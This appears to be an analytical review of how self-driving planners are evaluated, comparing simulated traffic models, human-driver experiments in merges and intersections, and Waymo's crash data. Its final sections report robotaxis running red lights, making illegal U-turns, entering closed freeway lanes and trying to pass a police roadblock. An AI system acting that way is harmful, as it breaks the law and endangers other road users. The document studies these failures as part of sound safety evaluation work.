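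| Traffic | Response when the AV enters in the merge | What a planner gets away with | What the test wrongly penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Keeps going if the recorded driver did | Ignoring its own effect on others | Merges that need someone to yield |
| IDM | Always brakes, but only once the AV is in the lane | Cutting in front of anyone | Edging forward, which has no effect |
| Learned | Usually does what was common in the recordings | Relying on typical courtesy | Unusual manoeuvres that the network handles badly |

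Log replay can make a safe departure from the recording look dangerous, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements and cannot react. *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from Baidu, tested the software that drives the company's robotaxis. In ordinary scenes, 92.3 per cent of runs were free of collisions under log replay, compared with 98.9 per cent when learned cars could react. In a separate set of scenes that had all ended in a collision under replay, 93.7 per cent were free of collisions when the cars could react. Most of these replay collisions therefore happened because the other car could not brake in response.

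However, the learned cars may brake too dependably, for example by reacting to a cut-in that a driver looking at a phone would not notice. Baidu trained them on recordings and then by reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty for collisions. The reinforcement learning cut their rate of collisions with the AV from 0.32 to 0.07 per cent in offline tests.

Baidu can also make the same model more or less aggressive by changing how it samples from the likely movements. In scenes with dense interaction, the rate of collisions with the AV was 2.1 per cent at the most conservative setting, 3.8 per cent at the default and 15.6 per cent at the most aggressive. An engineer can therefore raise the measured collision rate sevenfold without changing the planner, and one cannot tell from these figures which setting matches the drivers in a particular city.

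A planner can score higher in more aggressive traffic. In their benchmark for self-play policies, Distelzweig and colleagues created aggressive and cautious cars by changing the reward weights of one policy. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 20.8 out of 100 among the aggressive cars and 8.4 among the cautious ones. The benchmark gives zero to an AV that does not reach its goal, and slow, cautious cars probably block the way more often.

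### Two replacements for IDM traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with a diffusion model. The model gives each vehicle its own noise level at each moment, with little noise on past positions and goals and more on future positions. This lets the simulator insert the AV's latest actions, and the other cars' forecasts adjust to them ten times a second. A final step smooths the cars' paths.

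Only some of the cars react. The simulator ranks them by

interaction score = w_d × exp(−distance / threshold) + w_v × (relative speed / largest relative speed) + w_h × (1 − |cos(difference in heading)|)

and applies the diffusion model to the highest-ranked ones, while the rest replay their recordings. This saves computation and keeps the scene close to real traffic, but it suits junctions better than merges. A car crossing the AV's path scores on all three terms. A car beside the AV on a motorway, with the same speed and heading, scores only on distance, although it is the one that must make room. If enough other cars rank above it, it will replay its recording and ignore the AV.

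Hagedorn and colleagues instead put SMART into nuPlan, after training it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. Every half-second, the network chooses each car's next movement from the current scene. They tested 14 planners, including the recorded human drive. Their SMART cars always make the most probable movement, so that the simulation is repeatable. A driver with a 10 per cent chance of refusing to yield will therefore never refuse, and a planner that ignores small chances of refusal does as well in this test as it does among IDM cars.

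Both studies used Test14-hard, the set of scenes on which PDM-Closed did worst. The PlanTF and Diffusion Planner networks learned to drive by imitation, and CaRL learned by reinforcement learning among IDM cars.

| Planner | Peng and colleagues: IDM | Peng and colleagues: diffusion | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM | Hagedorn and colleagues: SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 | 69 | 64 |
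| IDM planner | 62.26 | 57.49 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 76 | 74 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | – | – | 85 | 82 |

PDM-Closed led PlanTF by 15 points in traffic made up of IDM cars but trailed it by 6 in diffusion traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simple behaviour of IDM cars and lose this advantage in realistic traffic.

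In this traffic, PlanTF drove better than PDM-Closed when neither failed badly, but it did not fail less often. PDM-Closed avoided a score of zero, which nuPlan gives for failures such as at-fault collisions or leaving the road, in 220 of 272 scenes (80.9 per cent), and PlanTF did so in 216 (79.4 per cent). The reversal came from the scenes in which both avoided such a failure, where PDM-Closed averaged about 83 points and PlanTF about 92. PlanTF also scored above half marks on every core measure in 67 per cent of scenes, against 47 per cent for PDM-Closed.

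### Does IDM traffic overstate how well planners drive?

In both studies, the rule-based planners PDM-Closed and IDM lost points on hard scenes when the IDM cars were replaced. PDM-Closed lost 8 points in one study and 2 in the other.

The studies disagree about the planners that learned by imitation. These planners mostly scored higher in diffusion traffic than in IDM traffic but mostly scored lower in SMART traffic, which led Hagedorn and colleagues to conclude that IDM traffic overstates nearly every planner's performance. The disagreement probably comes mostly from the replacement traffic rather than from how the studies ran the tests, because their scores with IDM cars are within about 1.5 points of each other for every planner in the table.

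The recorded human drive gained 17 points in diffusion traffic and lost 5 in SMART traffic. This may be because traffic in nuPlan-R stays close to what the recorded driver met. Some cars replay the recording, and the others steer towards goals that probably come from it too. A drive that copies the recording fits into this traffic, and a planner that learned to imitate such drives would also benefit. SMART cars have no recorded goal and may depart from the recording. In one scene, a SMART car turned right and then stopped at the side of the road. If this explanation is right, part of PlanTF's gain comes from how closely the test follows the recordings, but neither study tested this.

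Hagedorn and colleagues also found that the loss depended on the scenes. On the validation set, imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based ones 2.0, but on Test14-hard imitation planners lost 2.8 and rule-based ones 4.5. Much of the loss on the validation set came from slower progress, shorter time to collision and less comfort, because IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early. In scenes with several lanes, some planners did better among SMART cars, which respond to vehicles in the next lane. The IDM planner, for example, gained 9 points on lane changes. In IDM traffic, every vehicle, including the planner's, ignores the adjacent lane until another car appears in front of it, and then brakes hard.

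The hardest test was a set of 30 lane changes from interPlan, with ten scenes at each of three traffic densities. When SMART replaced the IDM, CaRL's score rose from 63 to 69 in light traffic and from 38 to 49 in medium traffic, but fell from 66 to 29 in dense traffic. PDM-Closed, which stays in its lane, fell from 62 to 46 in dense traffic. Because each average covers only ten scenes, a single scene can move it by 10 points.

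### How Waymo scores realism

The claim that learned traffic is more realistic than IDM traffic is based largely on Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark. For each scene, the simulator generates 32 possible futures. The benchmark uses them to estimate how probable the one recorded future was, and averages the result over features such as speed and time to collision.

On the 2025 test set, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists scores of 0.399 for cars that keep a constant velocity, 0.720 for the diffusion model VBD and 0.786 for SMART-R1, which is close to the best published result. On the 2024 version, Hagedorn and colleagues give the IDM 0.62 and SMART 0.76, and *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator.

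These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse (2025) submitted 32 copies of the recorded future, using scenes without collisions or off-road events, and scored 0.820. Random driving scored 0.454. Collisions and leaving the road carry half the total weight, and the software counts only whether each happened in a rollout. One collision in every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every moment of a single rollout barely changed it.

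The recordings also contain errors. In 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3 per cent. Nearly all of these were probably labelling mistakes. A simulated driver that copied every recorded movement but never collided or left the road had a realism score of only 0.72, which would put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains traffic models further with the realism score as the reward, which may teach them to reproduce such mistakes.

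A more basic problem for testing planners is that the score pools each feature over the whole rollout and so discards its timing. A driver who brakes 3 seconds before the AV moves and one who brakes because the AV moved can produce the same histograms of speed and acceleration. A simulator can therefore score well if its drivers brake the right amount, even if they aren't responding to the AV.

The simulator also moves the AV, and Waymo scores that motion against the recording. Suppose the AV waited in the recorded merge and the human drove on. In one model, drivers would brake for an AV that enters, and in another they would hit it. If both models predict that the AV waits, both predict that the human drives on, so they get the same realism score even though q is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

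### Simulated drivers and an unexpected AV

Some traffic models fail as soon as they lose control of the AV. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, made the AV follow its recorded path while the model controlled all the other traffic. In one scene, the AV stopped at a yellow light and the car behind hit it without reacting. When the model controlled both cars, it sent the AV through the junction, so the conflict never arose.

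Schofield and colleagues counted how often a scene's realism score dropped by more than 0.05 when the model no longer controlled the AV. This happened in 16.7 per cent of scenes for TrafficBots and 35.6 per cent for GUMP, although GUMP had the higher realism score. The rate for SMART was 0.6 per cent, which they attribute to its training, in which the network always receives recorded motion instead of its own output. When they trained TrafficBots with randomly chosen vehicles following their recordings, its rate fell to 7.2 per cent and its realism score barely changed.

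The AV in SMART's test still did what the recorded driver had done, so the result does not show that SMART can handle an unusual manoeuvre. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested departures from the recording. They had Diffusion Planner propose new paths for the AV, filtered out those that were impossible or caused no conflict, and checked the rest by hand. This left 2,636 scenes, in which the AV turns a different way, shifts sideways or changes its timing, and keeps to that path whatever other road users do. Under log replay, a car collided with the AV in 83 per cent of these scenes.

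The table counts collisions with the AV in which the simulated driver was at fault.

| Model | Average distance from the recording | Collisions per 100 scenes, model also drives the AV | Collisions per 100 scenes, AV departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| SMART with CAT-K training | 0.80 m | 1.0 | 14.3 |

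When the AV departed from the recordings, SMART's collisions rose elevenfold. MTR, an older predictor whose forecasts were three times further from the recordings, collided almost as rarely as when the AV followed them. CAT-K training made SMART more realistic but did not improve its reactions. Learned traffic can therefore cause crashes that a human driver would have avoided, and these may lower the score of the planner under test.

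Zhang and colleagues have no figure for how often human drivers would have collided in the same scenes. The AV never brakes, which exaggerates the danger. Counting collisions also favours simulated drivers who brake for everything, and such drivers would make an aggressive AV look safe.

The measured safety of a planner also depends on how hard the simulated drivers brake. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compared several simulators with recorded driving in 288 scenes and found that the simulated cars reacted at about the right time but not with the right force. In World Engine, one of the simulators, the median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² for the recorded drivers. A car closing on the AV at 5 m/s needs 5.4 metres to match its speed at the recorded rate but only 2.7 metres at the simulated one, so an AV that leaves a gap of 4 metres would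 avoid a collision in simulation and cause one on the road.

Recordings contain no responses to manoeuvres that the AV did not make, so *ReactDrive* (2026) asked people to judge simulated responses. Participants compared videos from two simulators with the same starting scene and the same AV manoeuvre, and preferred ReactDrive's responses in 96 per cent of comparisons. People can recognise an error such as one car driving through another, but in a merge both braking and continuing can look plausible, so their preferences cannot be used to determine whether q is 2 or 20 per cent.

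### Planners and traffic trained on the same data

Learned traffic could favour learned planners just because both were trained on the same recordings. Hagedorn and colleagues' results are evidence against a large effect. Their SMART traffic model and the imitation planners were all trained on nuPlan, yet most of those planners still lost points in SMART traffic. In nuPlan-R, Diffusion Planner most resembles the traffic model, since both use diffusion, but PlanTF's score rose nearly twice as much.

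Distelzweig and colleagues ran SMART and a self-play policy both as planners and as traffic on the same 1,000 interactive scenes, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows how many points each planner gained when another kind of traffic replaced the IDM cars.

| Planner | Gain in self-play traffic | Gain in SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 5.1 | 6.3 |
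| Self-play policy | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| SMART | 5.7 | 8.6 |

In traffic made up of copies of the self-play policy, that policy gained about 9 points more than the other planners did. SMART gained the most in SMART traffic, but only 2 points more than PDM-Closed, which did not learn from recordings. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, SMART lost 1.6 points in its own traffic. Driving among copies of itself therefore clearly helped the self-play policy but helped SMART little or not at all. PDM-Closed gained points in this test but lost points in both nuPlan studies, perhaps because the benchmark used here requires the AV to reach its goal, which is easier when other traffic makes room.

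Dense SMART traffic was hard for most planners, however they had trained. CaRL, which trained among IDM cars, fell from 66 to 29, and Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the drop to that training. But PlanTF also fell, from 74 to 42, as did DTPP, which learned from recorded driving, from 73 to 24.

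## Experiments with human drivers

Simulated drivers respond the way they were programmed or trained to, so only a test with people can show how people respond to a planner that expects them to make room. Few developers of these planners have run such a test. Sadigh's group did, with a handful of volunteers, but mainly to see whether the AV could influence them.

### Merging with a planner and with a person

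Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, compared the leader-follower planner from Sadigh's group with human drivers in the same merge. Twenty people in ten pairs wore virtual-reality headsets and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers used cruise control to hold each car's speed until the merging lane began, so that they could set how the cars met. The drivers then took over. Each person drove 40 trials in random order, 20 with their partner and 20 with the AV. In each set of 20, they came from the ramp in half the trials and were already on the highway in the other half.

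The researchers told the participants that they would only meet each other. The AVs were green and grey, and the participants' cars were yellow and blue, so that people could later describe the cars separately.

| | With a person | With the AV |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, participant on the highway | 2 in 200 | 5 in 200 |
| Collisions, participant on the ramp | 1 in 200 | 6 in 200 |
| Total | 3 in 400 | 11 in 400 |

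Scarì and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in collisions and concluded that the AV did not significantly increase the risk, but this is far from showing equal safety. An exact test on 11 collisions against 3 gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1 to about 20, so the data are consistent with an AV that is as safe as a person and with one that collides 20 times as often. The experiment would have needed about 2,300 trials of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

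The human baseline is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Ten pairs driving 20 trials each had 200 encounters, and the 400 human trials seem to count each encounter twice, once for each driver. Three collisions in 200 encounters would be a rate of 1.5 per cent, and the interval for the ratio would then run from about 0.5 to 10. The trials are also not independent, since a few participants could account for most of the collisions.

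The researchers left all 14 collisions out of the later analysis because they wanted to understand typical merges, but rare bad merges matter most for a planner. Eleven of the collisions were with the AV and three were with human drivers, so if drivers were most confused just before a crash, leaving out these trials also makes the AV look slightly better on every other measure.

### What the participants noticed

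Even without the collisions, the AV did worse than a human-driven car. Participants looked at it for significantly longer, both from the ramp and from the highway. They also used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt throughout each trial. At the moment the merging car crossed the line, they reported feeling safe less often with the AV.

Thirteen of the 20 participants said that cars of different colours behaved differently, and on average they rated the difference 3.75 out of 5. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the AVs aggressive or complained of abrupt changes of speed. The questionnaire asked directly about colours, which may have prompted some of these answers, but the gaze and safety measures were taken during the drive.

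The headset view had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to follow the car behind, which a driver on a real ramp can do with short glances. Some also found the headset tiring. Mirrors were missing in both kinds of trial, so their absence cannot explain the whole difference. It may have made the difference larger, though, because a car that changes speed unexpectedly needs more checks, and each one required a head turn. The missing mirrors probably also raised the number of collisions overall, so neither collision rate applies to real roads.

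Scarì and colleagues also changed the original controller. They gave it a more realistic steering model, matched its limits to the simulated car, and then had to choose new reward weights, so the results apply to that version. With other weights, the AV might have driven more smoothly or collided more often. The experiment cannot show whether the problems came from the weights or from the assumption that the human will follow the AV's lead. Most participants were students and researchers at one technical university, with an average age of 26.

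### Response maps

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which fifty licensed drivers from New York City, with an average age of 27.5, drove in virtual reality through an intersection with yield signs. An AV matched their speed on the approach so that both cars arrived at about the same time. The experiment used three types of AV. One always yielded, one never did, and a responsive type decided whether to yield using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

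| AV | Human crossed first | AV crossed first | Share of trials with the human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 | 48 | 76% |
| Responsive | 116 | 84 | 58% |
| Never yields | 10 | 185 | 5% |

The experimenters controlled the AV's behaviour, so the table provides the kind of evidence that learned predictors lack. The human went first in 5 per cent of the trials with an AV that never yielded. This is close to the 4 per cent threshold in the merge with fixed payoffs, but it is not an estimate of q, the chance that the human keeps going when the AV enters, because some of those ten drivers may have reached the intersection earlier.

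A response map predicts how hard a driver accelerates or brakes from where both cars have recently been:

acceleration = w_h · (human's positions) + w_AV · (AV's positions) + b

The positions cover 3 seconds and end half a second before the prediction, to allow for the driver's reaction time. Acceleration ranges from −1 to 1. Broaddus and colleagues fitted a separate map for each combination of intersection scenario, AV type and who crossed first. Of the 42 combinations, 31 had enough trials.

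Each map was tested on trials withheld from the fitting. Every map had a mean squared error below 1, where the largest possible error is 4, and the two highest errors were 0.63 and 0.59. An error below 1 is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecast that drivers never touch the pedals would also have an error of at most 1, because all recorded values lie between −1 and 1. Comparing the maps with versions that leave out the AV's positions would show how much those positions improve the predictions.

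The heat maps differ between AVs, though the researchers did not test the differences statistically. In one scenario, drivers braked when a yielding or responsive AV came close, but accelerated when the AV was one that never yields, apparently expecting it to be gone in time. Where neither car had clear priority, drivers accelerated earlier for the yielding AV.

A planner could not use the maps directly, because choosing one requires knowing who will cross first. Sorting the trials by who crossed first also creates a selection problem again. In most of the 48 trials in which a yielding AV still went first, the human held back, so a map fitted to these trials describes hesitant drivers.

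### A merging model based on communication and risk

Reward maximisers and game players compare the outcomes of their options. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, propose a driver who keeps to a plan until it feels too risky. The three had earlier found that a reward-maximising model reproduced only 40 per cent of the recorded lane changes to which they could fit it. Their alternative works as follows for each of two drivers:

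1. The driver plans a path for the next few seconds that is comfortable and keeps up speed.
2. The driver watches the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and forms a belief about where it will be at each future moment. Inconsistent motion makes this belief more spread out.
3. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap if the driver keeps to the plan.
4. When the risk exceeds the driver's upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it back down. When it has stayed below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

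The model also shifts the thresholds according to who is expected to act, which is usually the driver behind.

In the merge, this driver keeps going until the AV's motion raises the perceived risk above the threshold, so q depends on how early and how clearly the AV moves. Suppose the driver expects the AV to be level with them at the merge point, and the cars would touch if their centres were within 4.5 metres of each other. If the AV has moved steadily, the driver's belief about its position might have a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the perceived risk would be 87 per cent. If it has sped up and slowed down, the standard deviation might be 9 metres and the risk 38 per cent. A driver with a threshold of 50 per cent would brake only if the AV had moved steadily.

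Siebinga and colleagues fitted the model to nine pairs of people who had driven 990 trials in a simulator with a view from above. The drivers controlled only their speed, neither had priority, and in every trial the cars would have collided if both had held their speed. The fitted upper thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. In one pair, the driver with a threshold of 0.49 did most of the avoiding and the one with 0.63 hardly reacted, and the simulated pair behaved the same way. There were 29 collisions with the model and 28 with the human drivers. The average gap between the cars was 4.8 metres with the model and 4.5 metres with the human drivers.

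The model agrees well with the drivers' behaviour, but the researchers fitted its thresholds to the same trials used for the comparison and set ten other parameters by hand. It can therefore reproduce how these drivers behaved, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts how new ones will. Sometimes both simulated drivers braked and misread each other, and one came to a complete stop, which no person did. When the difference in speed between the cars was larger, the strength of the model's reactions also changed in the opposite direction from people's.

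Using the model in a planner would be difficult because an AV meets a driver for only a few seconds and, until that driver reacts, the AV can learn only that the threshold has not been crossed. The model also does not yet include steering, right of way or indicator lights.

Other researchers are testing driver models with similar set-ups. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tested two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as drivers in the same merging task without fitting them to human data. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) describes another model of communication between drivers. Ten people judged the model from both sides of a merge in linked simulators.

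### Drivers who learn what an AV does

People also change their driving once they know how an AV behaves. In Scarì's experiment, all 13 participants who noticed a difference between the cars said they had adjusted to it, though one only slightly. Seven became more cautious and let the AV go or kept their distance, while five sped up to get in front of it. One of these five said that seeing the car's colour was enough to decide this. If a planner had estimated q from first encounters, its estimates would soon have been wrong for both groups.

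A cautious AV gives drivers a reason to go first. Suppose a driver has met an AV n times, the AV has waited every time, and the driver estimates the chance that it will enter next time as 1/(n + 2). With the fixed payoffs, a driver who must decide before seeing what the AV does should keep going once that chance is below 3 per cent, which takes 32 encounters. With a crash penalty of 10,000, it takes more than 3,300, but drivers also learn from one another. If a software update then makes the AV enter, it will meet drivers who have learned to keep going.

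A nudge towards the lane can lose its effect in the same way. If drivers learn that the AV withdraws whenever they hold their speed, more of them will do so. Once q passes 75 per cent, edging forward is worth less than waiting.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the AV and 9.6 metres in front of human drivers. Among cars travelling at similar speeds, the medians were 7.5 and 9.3 metres. The researchers suggest that some drivers exploit the AV's caution, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably. They cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, which also found shorter gaps and closer following around an AV, and two studies that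 found people following AVs more closely than they follow other drivers.

The cut-in result is weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins in front of the AV, the human's car was going at least as fast as the AV, so the gap was not shrinking, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Gaps below 5 metres were rarer in front of the AV (9 per cent) than in front of people (14 per cent). The median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap partway through it. This should be impossible if both measure the space between bumpers. Each recorded scene lasts only 9 seconds, which is too short to observe any driver learning.

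Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the AV's own driving could produce part of the effect, because an AV that follows farther behind leaves more room to cut in. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), for example, the open-source driving software Autoware followed another car at a median gap of 8.5 seconds, or about 128 metres at 15 m/s. The study counts gaps of up to 2.2 seconds as normal.

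A change in traffic can also be mistaken for a change in drivers' habits. In the driving-simulator experiment of *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people spent 28.5 per cent of their following time at short gaps when automated trucks were few, and 18.1 per cent when they were common. The share fell because people were behind a truck more often and kept longer gaps behind trucks, not because they had become more careful.

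### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has changed how its cars behave among other drivers. Its head of design told the radio station Michigan Public (2024) that a car might "nudge a little bit forward" at an intersection to signal that it was about to turn. By December 2025 the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", a senior manager said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). The manager said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco without the change. According to Futurism's account of the same story, people had seen Waymo cars make illegal U-turns, change lanes aggressively and run red lights.

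Waymo publishes its crash record, based on reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The estimate is based on police reports and raised to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

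| Crashes with a reported injury | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Waymo also had far fewer crashes with serious injuries, about 3 against an expected 58. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the benchmark's. One plausible reason is that an AV can avoid hitting the car ahead but has little control over the driver behind, who may follow too closely or not expect it to brake. But the figures do not show which car ran into which.

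The recorded rate of injury crashes has not risen since the cars became more assertive. In data up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. In the next three months it had about 25 over 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million. Part of that fall comes from easier roads, because the benchmark for those miles was also lower. Waymo's rate was about 84 per cent below the benchmark in those three months, compared with 82 per cent before.

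The company does not separate the miles by software version, so this is not a controlled test of assertive driving. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo cuts in and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the crash does not count, although a planner might cause this kind of crash by overestimating how readily other drivers will yield. The figures do not include close calls either. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services.

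Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, where its cars have recently had trouble. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites NHTSA's recall notice, which reports that robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California banned the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled more than 4,400 vehicles for a software fix. It also suspended freeway driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

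*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a robotaxi that tried to get round police cars holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock on a San Francisco freeway. If its planner treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, overtaking would have seemed the right choice. Most human drivers would have recognised that the police were driving slowly on purpose. Waymo's freeway service is suspended, so its cars are for now gathering little new evidence about high-speed merges.
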